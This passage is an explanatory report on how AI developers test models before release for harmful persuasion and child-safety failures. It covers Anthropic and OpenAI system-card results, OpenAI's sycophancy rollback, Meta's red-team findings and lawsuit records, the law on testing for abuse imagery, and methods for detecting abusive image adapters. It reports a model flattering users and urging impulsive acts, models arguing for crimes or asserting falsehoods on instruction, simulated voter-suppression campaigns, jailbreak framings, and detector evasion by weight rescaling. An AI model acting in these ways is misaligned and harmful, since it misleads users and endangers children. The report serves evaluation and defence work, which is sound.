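Money is not the main obstacle to these experiments. Hackenburg and Wagner's team paid ordinary people £12 an hour to act as persuaders. At that rate, half-hour sessions with 1,000 participants would cost about £6,000, plus fees and bonuses. This is far more than a run of APE costs, but a trivial amount for a company that trains frontier models.

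Statistical power is a bigger problem, as in Google's 610-person study of Gemini 3 Pro. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ points between two models, a developer needs about

n = 16σ² / δ²

people per model, where σ is the standard deviation of individual changes in belief. The margins of error in the conspiracy experiments suggest a σ of roughly 20 points. Detecting a five-point difference would then take about 250 people per model, and a two-point difference about 1,600. The developer would have to repeat this for each subject and country it cared about, because results from one don't reliably apply to another.

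The most informative experiments take too long to run between releases. Google released a general-purpose Gemini model about every five weeks, on average, between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon. An eight-week field experiment would take longer than that, and a six-month follow-up would end several models later. A developer has time for a single-session experiment if it recruits participants quickly, but the result won't show how long the effect lasts or whether it occurs in ordinary use.

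It would make sense for developers to run large experiments on people for each new generation of models and after any training that might make a model more persuasive, rather than for every version. These experiments can also test whether a safeguard protects people. In the conspiracy experiments, instructing the model to use only accurate arguments gave partial protection. For persuasion to serious crime or child abuse, though, the attempt rate is still the only measure developers have.

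## What developers' own records show about tests and release decisions

Developers publish much more about how often their models handle harmful requests safely than about how often the models will argue for a crime. Their system cards, OpenAI's account of a failed update and documents from a lawsuit against Meta show which tests companies run and what they do with the results.

### Child safety at Anthropic

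Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. The previous version, 5.1, was released in September and split the same way. The scores for 5.1 show in some detail how Anthropic tests child safety, but they don't apply to 5.2.

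Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models reports two kinds of child-safety test, both run on the final version. In the single-turn test, the model receives one request in one of seven languages, and Anthropic measures the share of replies that don't help with the harm. In the multi-turn test, Anthropic's policy experts describe a user's character, aims and tactics. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, plays that user and tries to steer the conversation towards harm. The tested model passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout.

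Anthropic ran both tests through the API with no system prompt, and again with a nearly final version of the system prompt for its consumer app, claude.ai. It left out other protections that it uses in production, such as real-time monitoring.

| Model | Single-turn, API | Multi-turn, API | Multi-turn, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 88% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 86% | 99% |
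| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.9% | 84% | 100% |

Results depend heavily on the format of the test. Fable 5.1 failed on about 1 in 1,000 single-turn requests, but in about 1 in 6 of the longer conversations on the API. Publishing only the single-turn score would have made the model look almost perfect.

The model reliably refused openly abusive requests. It did worse when the user gave an academic or protective reason for asking, and in some of these conversations it went into operational detail about grooming. Anthropic argues that the same detail is available in literature on protecting children, so it wouldn't meaningfully help an abuser. That may be true of each fact, but a chatbot can also select facts and apply them to one person's situation, which a leaflet can't do. A small number of replies also gave some technical help with building systems to make or distribute abuse material. (Claude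 itself produces only text.)

The claude.ai system prompt raised the multi-turn score from 84% to 100%, and Anthropic encourages companies that use the API to write similar protections into their own prompts. Anthropic allows only adults on claude.ai, so a company building a Claude product for children would have to use the API, where the model's protections are weaker by default. Anthropic requires such companies to add safeguards, but its scores don't measure how well those safeguards work.

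The scores are also fairly imprecise. Anthropic gives a margin of error of six points on the 84%, which is the margin expected from about 140 independent conversations. If the claude.ai test was the same size, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 2% by the zero-failure formula.

Anthropic correctly describes the multi-turn results as within the margin of error of recent models, but the API score has gone from 88% to 86% to 84% over three releases. This could easily be chance. It could also be a slow decline that no comparison of this size would detect, because Anthropic would need about 1,200 conversations per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 88% to 84%. A developer can partly avoid this problem by comparing each new model with a fixed standard instead of with the last few models.

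Anthropic itself ran most of the tests in the card. For hacking, it also hired outside companies, one of which spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. It names no outside tester for child safety, and it gives no pass mark or separate failure rate for requests to persuade someone else to abuse a child. The model argued well against simulated users who defended practices such as child marriage, but that test did not involve ordering the model to defend them.

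### Child safety at OpenAI

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a set of test conversations that OpenAI based on difficult examples from real use, built around cases that its existing models had handled badly. The score is the share of conversations in which the model's replies and actions stay within OpenAI's policies. OpenAI ran these tests without its filters and other product-level safeguards, and found that Astra did at least as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in every category.

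A test built from old models' mistakes is good for checking whether a new model repeats them, but its failure rate is much higher than in ordinary use, as OpenAI points out. A new model can also look better than the old ones because the testers chose prompts that the old ones failed. Suppose two models each fail a random 10% of prompts. On a set made only of the first model's failures, the first would score 0% and the second about 90%, though neither is safer. OpenAI's selection is presumably less extreme, but it still makes a higher score weaker evidence that a new model is safer than the last.

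OpenAI also tests how the model treats users under 18, in six categories:

- sexual content
- emotional reliance on the chatbot
- eating disorders
- self-harm
- gore
- age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges

Astra improved on Sol in all six. OpenAI also trains the model not to take part in romantic role-play with users the company knows or predicts to be under 18.

These tests come much closer than Anthropic's to the case of a child talking to a companion character. But OpenAI ran them with the protections for under-18s switched on, so they don't cover a 13-year-old whom the system takes for an adult. If the system recognised 80% of children and then behaved correctly 99% of the time, only about 79% of children would get the protected behaviour. The card's under-18 score would be 99%. (These numbers are invented, but any system that has to guess ages will have this problem.)

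For violence and self-harm, OpenAI also uses conversations in which no single message shows that the user means harm, but the conversation as a whole does. Astra improved on these too. OpenAI's tests with fixed jailbreak prompts cover biology, violence and hacking. Half the prompts in each area come from an attacker program that OpenAI didn't use in training, which is a sensible way to check whether the model has learned more than the training examples.

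Anthropic's and OpenAI's scores aren't comparable. Anthropic has an AI model play an invented user, while OpenAI draws on what real users wrote, and each company grades against its own policies. OpenAI also warns that its own scores from different cards are generally not comparable, because it keeps changing the prompts, graders and policies. Finding out which company's model is safer for children would require running the same test in the same way on both.

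### Persuasion as a reason to stop a release

OpenAI once had a formal rule against releasing models that were too persuasive. Under its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, OpenAI rated each model's risk in four categories: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, models acting autonomously, and persuasion. It could not release a model that still rated "high" in any category after safeguards.

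In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework and removed persuasion from the list of dangers it tracks. Under the revised framework, it tracks dangers that could cause severe harm on a very large scale and meet several other conditions, such as being measurable and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its written rules for model behavior, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

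Critics objected that persuasion can be very dangerous to particular groups, such as children, even if it doesn't threaten society as a whole. Two of OpenAI's three alternatives, enforcing usage restrictions and investigating misuse, also can't begin until people have the model. The third, written rules, can guide training and testing before release, but only if someone turns them into a test.

OpenAI's decision in April 2025 to stop using persuasiveness as a release gate has some merit. Experiments on people measure persuasion imprecisely, and its effects seem to be much smaller outside the laboratory than inside it. The old rule also probably would not have stopped a model from arguing for crime, because it concerned how persuasive a model was, not what it was willing to argue for. OpenAI rated GPT-4o only "medium" on persuasion and released it, and Kowal and colleagues later found that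 it argued for most of the serious crimes in their test.

Persuasion still doesn't seem to affect OpenAI's release decisions much. OpenAI begins the Astra card with the seven most important things to know about the model's safety, and the list includes hacking but not persuasion. Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the framework's "Critical" level for hacking, so OpenAI tightened its controls considerably.

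Anthropic has a two-tier threshold for manipulation. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can automate more than half of the practical steps in an influence campaign. It reaches Tier 2 if it can run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and can build relationships, exploit trust and change beliefs for the long term without people noticing.

Anthropic had a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training run two campaigns on simulated social media platforms, each lasting several weeks. In one, the model had to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting, and in the other it had to inflame divisions between groups of citizens. The simulation banned accounts and limited how often they could post, as real platforms do. Anthropic ran each scenario eight times at three levels of difficulty and reported the median score at the hardest level.

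| Model, with reduced safety training | Voter suppression (out of 32) | Polarisation (out of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

Mythos 5.1 scored in the Tier 2 range, but Anthropic called the result "inconclusive" because the model was close to the test's maximum score and because Claude simulated the people it tried to influence. Anthropic released the model and is developing a harder and more realistic test. The ordinary version of the model, with its full safety training, refused both tasks.

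Anthropic's objections to its own test are reasonable, since success with simulated people is a poor guide to success with real ones. But the test was designed to use simulated people from the start. A release gate should specify in advance what happens when a test is inconclusive. Otherwise, even a developer acting in good faith can notice a test's weaknesses only when the score is inconvenient. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who reviews system cards at length, makes a related complaint about the biological tests for the next version. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision there but wants to know what score would have crossed the threshold.

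The influence test also measures capability, in political campaigns. To measure propensity, Anthropic introduced 16 scenarios with ten conversations each, in which simulated users gradually reveal that they want to deceive the public. Even partial help counts as a failure, which is a good design because someone running such a campaign might ask only for help sorting posts or fixing code. In a separate test on violent extremism, Mythos 5.1 was slightly more willing than Mythos 5 to speak as an extremist when the user presented the request as academic or historical. When Mythos 5.1 judged the harm to be low, it also followed system prompts that told it to assert falsehoods more often than other recent Claude models did. Both findings are reasons to run APE on the model, since APE puts its order to persuade in the system prompt.

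### An update that passed its tests

OpenAI's clearest account of a failure concerns a milder form of harmful influence. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic: it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It did this without being asked. A model like this could plausibly encourage someone who was already thinking about a crime.

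The update combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer a chatbot that agrees with them. Testing each change separately would not have revealed a combined effect like this.

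The model went through four kinds of check before the full release:

1. Automated tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good.
2. Safety tests, which could block a release, dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy.
3. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model.
4. Expert testers talked with the model at length. Some of them said that it "felt" slightly off, though they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem.

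OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the testers' impressions. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial with users was misleading because it relied on their ratings, and a more flattering model gets better ratings if people like being flattered. A companion app that judged its characters by how long teenagers kept talking to them would have the same problem. This kind of trial is also not really a pre-release test, since the people in it are already using the model.

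OpenAI noticed the problem within two days of the full release. It changed the system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, a process that took about 24 hours. Despite this quick response, a very large number of people could have used the faulty version, since OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release checks, give more weight to what testers notice, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It also committed to treating problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the user trials look good. This last commitment matters most for persuasion, because a few alarming conversations may be all the evidence testers have. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance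 at the time, and its written rules already discouraged sycophancy, but neither had led to a release test.

### Meta's red-team results

Meta's records became public because New Mexico sued the company over harm to children on its platforms. At the trial in February 2026, the court saw an internal document from June 2025 with red-teaming results for a Meta chatbot product, which had very high failure rates.

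| Subject | Share of tests the chatbot failed |
|---|---|
| Child sexual exploitation | 66.8% |
| Sex-related crime, violent crime and hate | 63.6% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 54.8% |

Meta says these results are why it did not launch the product. If so, pre-release testing worked as it should. The headline of Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026) also describes the product as unreleased.

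Damon McCoy, a New York University professor and an expert witness in the case, took the results to describe a product that people could already use. NYU's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* likewise summarises the evidence as a finding that Meta's chatbots violated its content policies up to 67% of the time. If this reading is right, Meta either tested the product too late or knew about the failures and left the product available.

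Both accounts could be partly right. A company can test an unreleased product that runs on a model it already uses in other products, and those products might then have the same failures. A record of which model version and system prompt Meta tested, and of every product that used them, would settle most of the disagreement. Developers therefore have good reason to put exact version names on test results, even in internal documents.

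Whichever account is right, 66.8% does not mean that two thirds of children who used the chatbot would have met sexual content. Red-teamers choose their prompts to cause failures, and they usually keep the approaches that work. The rate among users depends on how often people send each kind of request as well as on how often the model fails:

rate in use = Σ (share of conversations of type k) × (failure rate on type k)

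If one conversation in 10,000 resembled the tests on child sexual exploitation, a failure rate of 66.8% would mean about 7 failures per 100,000 conversations. If ordinary users were less skilled than the testers and got a harmful reply only 10% of the time, there would be 1 failure per 100,000. That would still be 1,000 failures a month for a product with 100 million monthly conversations.

The rate per conversation can also understate the danger to one child. If a teenager had a romantic conversation with a companion character every night and the character responded unacceptably in 5% of them, the chance of at least one failure in 40 nights would be 1 − 0.95^40, or about 87%. A developer therefore needs the rate across all conversations to see how common the harm is, as well as the rate for heavy users to see who is harmed.

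The red-team figure is still useful for a release decision because it shows that a determined user could produce the failures without much trouble. If a chatbot fails most tests on child sexual exploitation, a company can decide it isn't ready without knowing how many children would be affected.

### Warnings from Meta's staff

Other documents in the case concern decisions Meta made before it had a product to test. LexisNexis' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors*, a news report on a court filing from January 2026, describes messages in which safety staff objected to chatbots built for romantic companionship. In January 2024, Meta's head of child safety policy wrote that letting adults create romantic companions who were under 18 would be neither advisable nor defensible. Meta's global head of safety agreed.

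New Mexico alleges that Meta, led by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejected its safety staff's recommendations. According to a summary of a February 2024 meeting, Zuckerberg wanted the rules to be less restrictive than proposed. In messages that March, employees wrote that they had pushed hard for parental controls but that the AI group's leaders had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. Meta released the chatbots in early 2024.

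Meta says the state cherry-picked the documents. Its spokesman pointed out that even these show that Zuckerberg wanted to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users and to stop adults from creating romantic characters under 18. The filing contains no messages written by Zuckerberg, so it relies on what other people said he had decided. That makes it good evidence that staff gave warnings, but weaker evidence of who overruled them and why.

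Testers score a model's replies against the company's rules, and those rules can be wrong. According to the same news report, Reuters found in August 2025 that Meta's guidelines described romantic or sensual conversation with a child as acceptable. Meta said this was an error and that it was changing its policies. Under those guidelines, even a realistic test with an accurate grader would have passed such a conversation. Someone outside the product team therefore has to check the scoring rules as well as the scores.

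Meta had the means to test from a child's point of view. *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini, and Character.AI*, The Decoder's summary of a WIRED investigation, describes a project in which hundreds of contractors posed as minors on rival companies' chatbots. They sent more than 45,000 prompts in one round in August 2025, many of them written as if by children in crisis. Meta called this responsible and standard safety testing. The rivals had not agreed to it, and the documents WIRED saw don't show what Meta did with the results, so the companies that could have fixed any failures may never have learned about them.

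### Where the process broke down

Measured against the three conditions for catching a behaviour before release, these cases broke down at different points.

| Case | Was there a suitable test? | Did it show the problem? | Did the release change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, sycophancy | No | Testers sensed something wrong | No |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, influence campaigns | Only with simulated people | Inconclusive | No |
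| Claude Fable 5.1, long child-safety conversations | Yes | Yes | Protected in the app, advice to API customers |
| Meta, June 2025 red teaming | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Meta, romantic companions | Staff warnings, not a test | Staff foresaw it | No, according to the state |

None of these is clearly a case in which a suitable test missed the behaviour. Google's outside test of Gemini 3 Pro may be one, if its 75,000 prompts included enough requests for persuasion. Such a miss is hard to find in a developer's own records because the developer sees only a good score. Somebody else usually discovers it by testing the released model.

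In several cases, people inside the company had some evidence of a problem before release. Better tests would have helped OpenAI with GPT-4o, but its testers' unease was already a reason to delay the release. The failure alleged in the Meta filing had nothing to do with measurement, so more testing would probably not have prevented it.

These records probably make developers look worse than they are, because rollbacks and lawsuits expose failures, while a company that fixes a flaw quietly may never mention it. Anthropic does describe one such fix. Before Fable 5.1's release, its reviewers noticed that the model sometimes validated self-harm as a way of coping. Anthropic added an instruction against this to the claude.ai system prompt, which partly solved the problem. With the full system prompt, the model behaved appropriately in 94% of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared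 with 60% on the API without one.

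## Testing for child sexual abuse material when producing it is a crime

Testers usually find out whether a model will produce something harmful by asking for it and looking at the result. If the result is an image of child sexual abuse, the tester may have committed a serious crime. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) states that in the United States and several other jurisdictions, even trying to generate such an image is unlawful, whatever the intent and whether or not the attempt succeeds. A developer therefore can't run the direct test without legal risk, even on a model it expects to refuse every request.

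### Text is easier to test than images

American federal law on CSAM covers visual depictions, so a chatbot's written reply is not CSAM under those statutes, although obscenity law can apply to text. This leaves considerable room for text-based testing, which includes Anthropic's and OpenAI's child-safety conversations and the APE statements on the sexual assault of minors.

British law is stricter about text. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, it is an offence to possess any item containing advice or guidance about sexually abusing children. Parliament wrote this law in 2015 with paedophile manuals in mind, but a saved transcript in which a chatbot explains how to groom a child could plausibly count as one of these items. A tester would have a defence if they could prove a legitimate reason for having it. The same defence exists for possessing an abuse image but not for making one,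 and generating an image counts as making it, so someone testing an image model is in a much weaker legal position than someone testing a chatbot.

Persuasion tests carry less legal risk than tests of direct help, because an argument that abuse is acceptable need not explain how to commit it. Some replies will do both, and testers can't know in advance which ones will. Testers would be sensible to take legal advice, limit who can read the transcripts and delete them when the work is done. But criminal law is not a good reason for a developer to leave persuasion to commit child abuse out of its tests.

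The British offence is due to widen. According to the Home Office's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the 2015 law leaves out computer-made images that look like photographs, so it mostly doesn't cover guides to making abuse images with AI. The new Act closes this gap and creates a similar offence in Scotland. After the change takes effect, a tester in Britain might need to prove a legitimate reason for keeping chatbot replies like the few in which Claude Fable 5.1 gave technical help with systems for making abuse material.

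### The risk to testers in the United States

Federal law bans sexually explicit images that show real children, are indistinguishable from images of real children, or have been altered to show an identifiable child. A separate law covers obscene images of minors, including drawings. A tester can't tell in advance which of these a model will produce.

A narrow defence covers someone who possesses fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police. It suits a person who comes across an image by accident but not a red team, which would lose the defence sooner if it were better at finding failures. If a model produced an illegal image once in 500 requests, a test of 5,000 requests would produce about ten.

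Court rulings on AI images don't help companies much either. In 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin held that the First Amendment protected a man's private possession of obscene AI-made images at home, while other charges against him went ahead. A company that tests a model on its own servers is in a different position. The ruling would help even less in Britain, where possessing either photorealistic or drawn abuse images is a crime. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) discusses what this legal difference between the two countries means for investigators.

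Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, wants Congress to create a safe harbour, which would legally protect people who test in good faith under set conditions. Stanford research she took part in found that legal risk discourages companies from testing their models directly for child sexual abuse material. She argues that the law deters people trying to prevent abuse images, while offenders ignore it. OpenAI made its own proposal for legal protection in April 2026.

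The most obvious objection to a safe harbour is that an offender could claim to be a tester. A safe harbour that anyone could invoke after an arrest would be dangerous, but one limited to organisations that had registered beforehand would be much harder to abuse. Tests would also create new abuse images, possibly with the faces of real children, and those images could leak. Conditions on storage and deletion would reduce that risk but not remove it. People may also have to look at the results, and Suriyakumar and colleagues point to the psychological burden of reviewing harmful outputs and the shortage of reviewers with the right expertise.

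A further objection is that a company might want the protection to cover lawsuits by victims as well as prosecution for the test itself. The case for immunity from lawsuits is much weaker, because a developer that found a serious failure and released the model anyway should not be better off for having tested it.

Bills about AI and child abuse don't necessarily address model testing. The PROACTIV AI Data Act, which two senators introduced in 2025, concerns developers who screen their training data for abuse images. Screening could make a model less likely to produce CSAM, but the developer wouldn't know from screening alone whether the finished model can still do so.

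### Britain's plan to authorise testers

Britain's approach is for the government to approve testers in advance. Lord Hanson, then a Home Office minister, set out the plan in November 2025 in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025). It covered tests for extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images as well as CSAM. Greenberg, in *UK Gov Approves Testing of AI to Curb Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, reported that charities and technology firms had been approved to start testing, but the plan was then only an amendment to a bill. The bill became law on 29 April 2026.

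The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a child sexual abuse image generator, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. A generator can be a program, a file or an online service, as long as somebody made or adapted it for creating abuse images. The Home Office says the offence is for offenders who optimise models for this purpose and will not criminalise AI developers. It is therefore aimed at image models that offenders have trained on abuse images, not ordinary ones that someone could misuse.

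The Act also lets a minister write regulations that give authorised testers a defence for two purposes: investigating whether someone built a system to create prohibited material, and testing whether a system could be used to create it. Pre-release testing of a general model falls under the second purpose. The regulations can cover offences including making and possessing indecent images of children, possessing a generator of such images, possessing an abuse manual, and sending indecent messages over a public network, so an authorisation could protect tests of text as well as images.

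The regulations can attach conditions to an authorisation, impose fees for it and allow the minister to suspend or withdraw it. They can also make breaking the conditions a crime punishable with a fine. Both Houses of Parliament have to approve the regulations first, under the general provisions of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, and the minister has to consult the Scottish and Northern Irish authorities on matters within their powers.

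Two law firms have given different accounts of what is in force. Kingsley Napley's *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026) says the Act takes effect on 29 June 2026. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), published four days after that date, says only some provisions have started. The official text supports DWF. Most of the Act starts only when a minister sets a date, and by late August the text showed no date for the offence of having an image generator.

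| Provision | Position in late August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Offence of making or possessing an abuse-image generator | Not in force |
| Offence of possessing guidance on making AI abuse images | Not in force |
| Offence of making or supplying tools that fake intimate images | In force since 29 June |
| Power to write regulations that protect authorised testers | In force since 29 June |
| Power to extend the Online Safety Act to AI services | In force since 29 April |

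The fourth row describes a power to write regulations, which protects nobody until a minister has used it and authorised a particular tester. The Act itself names no testers. Making AI abuse images was already illegal in Britain before 2026, so a company that started testing relying on the Act alone would take the same legal risk as before.

The image-generator offence has a defence for people who act to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A tester might be able to rely on it, but would have to prove it in court. The defence wouldn't cover any images the test produced, and the older law on making images has only narrow exceptions.

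The testing power does not require anyone to test. The Internet Watch Foundation's chief executive, Kerry Smith, said the plan "could be a vital step" towards making AI products safe before release. The NSPCC, a children's charity, objected that testing should be a duty for developers, not optional. I think the charity has the better argument on this point, because the developers with the weakest safeguards have the least reason to apply for a licence, pay a fee and find out how bad their model is. But a duty would only make sense once there were enough authorised testers to carry it out.

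Ministers could eventually create that duty by using their power to extend the Online Safety Act. They could apply the Act's rules on illegal content, including the duty to assess risks, to AI services and give the regulator, Ofcom, powers to enforce them. They have until 31 December 2026 to report to Parliament on their progress, unless they publish draft regulations before then. Although a duty to assess risk falls short of a duty to test, it would be hard to assess an image model's risk properly without some kind of test.

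### The European Union

The EU leaves most of the question to its member states. Its 2011 directive on child sexual abuse requires them to make it a crime to produce or possess abuse material, including realistic images of children who don't exist, intentionally and "without right". According to the preamble, this phrase allows a country to provide a defence for scientific or similar purposes. A country could therefore protect testers without a change in EU law, but the directive doesn't require it to, so a company that tests in several countries would need to check the law in each.

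In 2024 the European Commission proposed a new version of the directive that would deal with AI images more explicitly. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them adversarially for systemic risks, but this requirement doesn't give testers a defence under national criminal law if they produce illegal images.

### Testing the parts separately

Without a legal defence, developers have to test something other than the illegal output, starting with its lawful parts. An image model that can depict both children and adult sexual content may be able to combine the two, even if its training data contained no abuse images. Suriyakumar and colleagues cite evidence that filtering training data doesn't fully prevent this. A developer can lawfully measure how readily a model produces adult nudity and, in a separate test with ordinary clothed subjects, how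 well it depicts children.

A model that can't produce sexual images is less likely to produce abuse images. If a model can produce both sexual images and images of children, the developer knows it has to rely on safeguards, but the test doesn't show whether they prevent the model from combining the two. The test is also a poor guide to what an open-weight model can produce after fine-tuning, because further training can add whichever capability was missing.

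Researchers can study how models combine ideas by using a harmless combination, such as children wearing glasses, as a proxy. Ana-Maria Cretu and colleagues (2025) filtered most images of children out of a model's training data and found that it could often still produce a picture of a child wearing glasses, though it took a few more attempts. Glasses are a much simpler addition to a picture than sexual content, and developers don't train models to refuse to produce them, so the result is better evidence about data filtering than about refusals.

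The safeguards around a model can also be tested one at a time. Suppose a service has a filter on requests, an image model and a filter on finished images. The chance that an illegal request produces an image that reaches the user is

P(image reaches user) = a × b × c

where a is the share of requests that get past the first filter, b is the share of those for which the model makes an illegal image, and c is the share of those images that get past the second filter. The tester can't lawfully measure b, but it can't be more than 1. If the developer disconnects the image model and finds that the first filter misses 2% of requests, and an organisation that may lawfully hold abuse images finds that the second filter misses 5% of them, the overall failure rate should be at most 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1%.

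This limit depends on c being accurate for the images the model would produce. A filter trained on existing photographs may do worse on AI images in an unfamiliar style, and the requests that get past the first filter may be the ones that lead to unusual images. If c were 50% for those images, the limit would be 1%, ten times higher. The calculation also assumes that the filters are in place, which is not true once someone has downloaded an open-weight model.

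### Gaussian probing

Two research teams have tried to test models without generating outputs, by examining their internals. Both methods apply to LoRA adapters, which are small files that change what an image model produces. An offender can train an adapter on abuse images and share it, and anyone with the right base model can then load it. Platforms that host adapters want to identify the dangerous ones when users upload them.

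Suriyakumar and colleagues, who work at MIT, Boston University and the child-protection non-profit Thorn, call their method Gaussian probing. An image model of this kind (a diffusion model) makes a picture by starting with random noise and removing some of it in each of many steps. The method uses the same process but stops short of a picture:

1. Load the adapter into its base model.
2. Feed in random noise, with no written prompt.
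3. Run the noise-removal steps and record the activity of chosen layers inside the model.
4. Average this activity over the steps and over many different samples of noise.
5. Give the averages to a simple classifier that has learned from adapters whose training content is known.

In symbols, if H⁽ᵗ⁾(Δ; ν) is the internal activity at step t when a model with adapter Δ receives noise ν, the adapter's signature is

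Φ(Δ) = (1/m) Σⱼ (1/T) Σₜ H⁽ᵗ⁾(Δ; νⱼ)

for m samples of noise and T steps. The idea is that an adapter has to change the model's internal activity in order to change its pictures, and that adapters with similar content will change it in similar ways. The software never converts the final data into an image. A cautious British tester would still want to discard that data, because the law there treats stored data that can be converted into an indecent image as if it were the image.

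The researchers developed the method on lawful material. They trained 1,000 adapters on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography, and varied the training settings at random so that the classifier couldn't rely on them. They did this with three base models, Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and FLUX.1-dev. As a baseline, they trained a classifier on a compressed version of the adapter's raw weights.

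Both approaches worked well, and the baseline did better on two of the three base models when tested on datasets the classifiers had never seen. But the baseline had partly learned to recognise particular datasets. It could often tell two collections of ordinary pictures apart, which doesn't help to find harmful content. Gaussian probing largely avoided this problem on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX, where it was close to guessing on that task but good at separating ordinary from pornographic adapters.

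The researchers tested both methods on about 1,000 SDXL adapters from Civitai, a public hosting site. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a classifier ranks a random pornographic adapter above a random ordinary one, so guessing scores 0.5. The baseline scored 0.920 and Gaussian probing 0.924. The researchers then rescaled the weights to remove differences in overall size, which someone trying to hide an adapter could also do. The baseline fell to 0.832, while Gaussian probing scored 0.943. The baseline had relied on people's tendency to train pornographic adapters with different settings from ordinary ones.

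### What 100% detection means

The researchers tested the method on real CSAM adapters through organisations with legal authority to hold them, and never possessed the adapters themselves. The classifier had to distinguish these from ordinary and adult adapters, and it identified every CSAM adapter.

| Base model | CSAM adapters | Noise samples per adapter | Found | 95% upper limit on the share missed |
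|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 512 | 18 | 15.3% |
| SDXL | 34 | 512 | 34 | 8.4% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 4 | 74 | 4.0% |

The last column applies the zero-failure formula. With 18 adapters, a method that missed one in seven could still have had a perfect score. Even these limits are optimistic if the adapters are related. An offender may make several adapters from similar images, and if some were in the training set and others in the test set, the test was easier than classifying a new offender's work would be. The researchers withhold the adapters' sources for security reasons, so outsiders can't check this. They describe the result as evidence that the groups can be separated, not as a claim of near-perfect detection in use.

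Gaussian probing still compares well with the baseline. Classifiers that used raw weights had AUROCs of only 0.68 to 0.87 at identifying the CSAM adapters, probably because they had so few examples to learn from. Gaussian probing reduces each adapter to a much smaller set of numbers, which helps when examples are scarce.

False alarms are likely to be the bigger practical problem. The classifier wrongly flagged under 1% of ordinary adapters for the two Stable Diffusion models and 4.2% for FLUX, where security and computing constraints limited the researchers to four noise samples. Suppose users upload 100,000 adapters and 100 of them are for CSAM. A method that found all 100 and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would produce about 1,100 flags, and one in eleven would be correct. At 4.2%, one in 43 would be correct. The platform couldn't check the flags by generating images, so it would need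 specialists with legal authority to check them, or would have to remove many harmless adapters.

The classifier also flagged a few adapters from the adult group, which were counted as false alarms. Suriyakumar and colleagues note that some of these may have been trained on abuse images. If so, the method would be better than its error rate suggests, but somebody would have to investigate those adapters to find out.

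The researchers tested only one form of evasion, rescaling, and ask others to report weaknesses privately before publishing them. Their method was designed to avoid the legal problem, but the problem still limits it. They chose not to tune the noise to make the classifier more accurate, because noise that brings out the harmful content might come close to generating it, and the attempt could look like intent to generate it.

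### Reading the adapter's weights

Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, go a step further and don't run the model at all. They work at Britain's AI Security Institute and published their method in July 2026. An adapter changes each of the model's weight matrices by adding a matrix ΔW. In the simplest case,

ΔW = γ w aᵀ

where a is the pattern in the input that activates the change, w is the direction in which the model's internal activity then moves, and γ is the strength. Singular value decomposition, a standard operation in linear algebra, recovers the direction w from ΔW whatever the strength. Real adapters are more complicated, so Africa and colleagues take the strongest such direction in each of a set of layers, join them into one long list of numbers and train a simple classifier on it. This takes no prompts, images or specialised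 chips.

The tests used only harmless adapters. The main set has 957 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 in seven categories, including faces of different ages, birds, scenes and textures. The age category, which uses synthetic faces grouped as child, youth and adult, is the closest lawful substitute for CSAM. The table compares the method's AUROC with that of Gaussian probing on the same adapters.

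| What the classifier had to identify | Weights alone | Gaussian probing |
|---|---|---|
| Age group of the faces | 0.993 | 0.967 |
| Genus of plants or animals | 0.987 | 0.860 |
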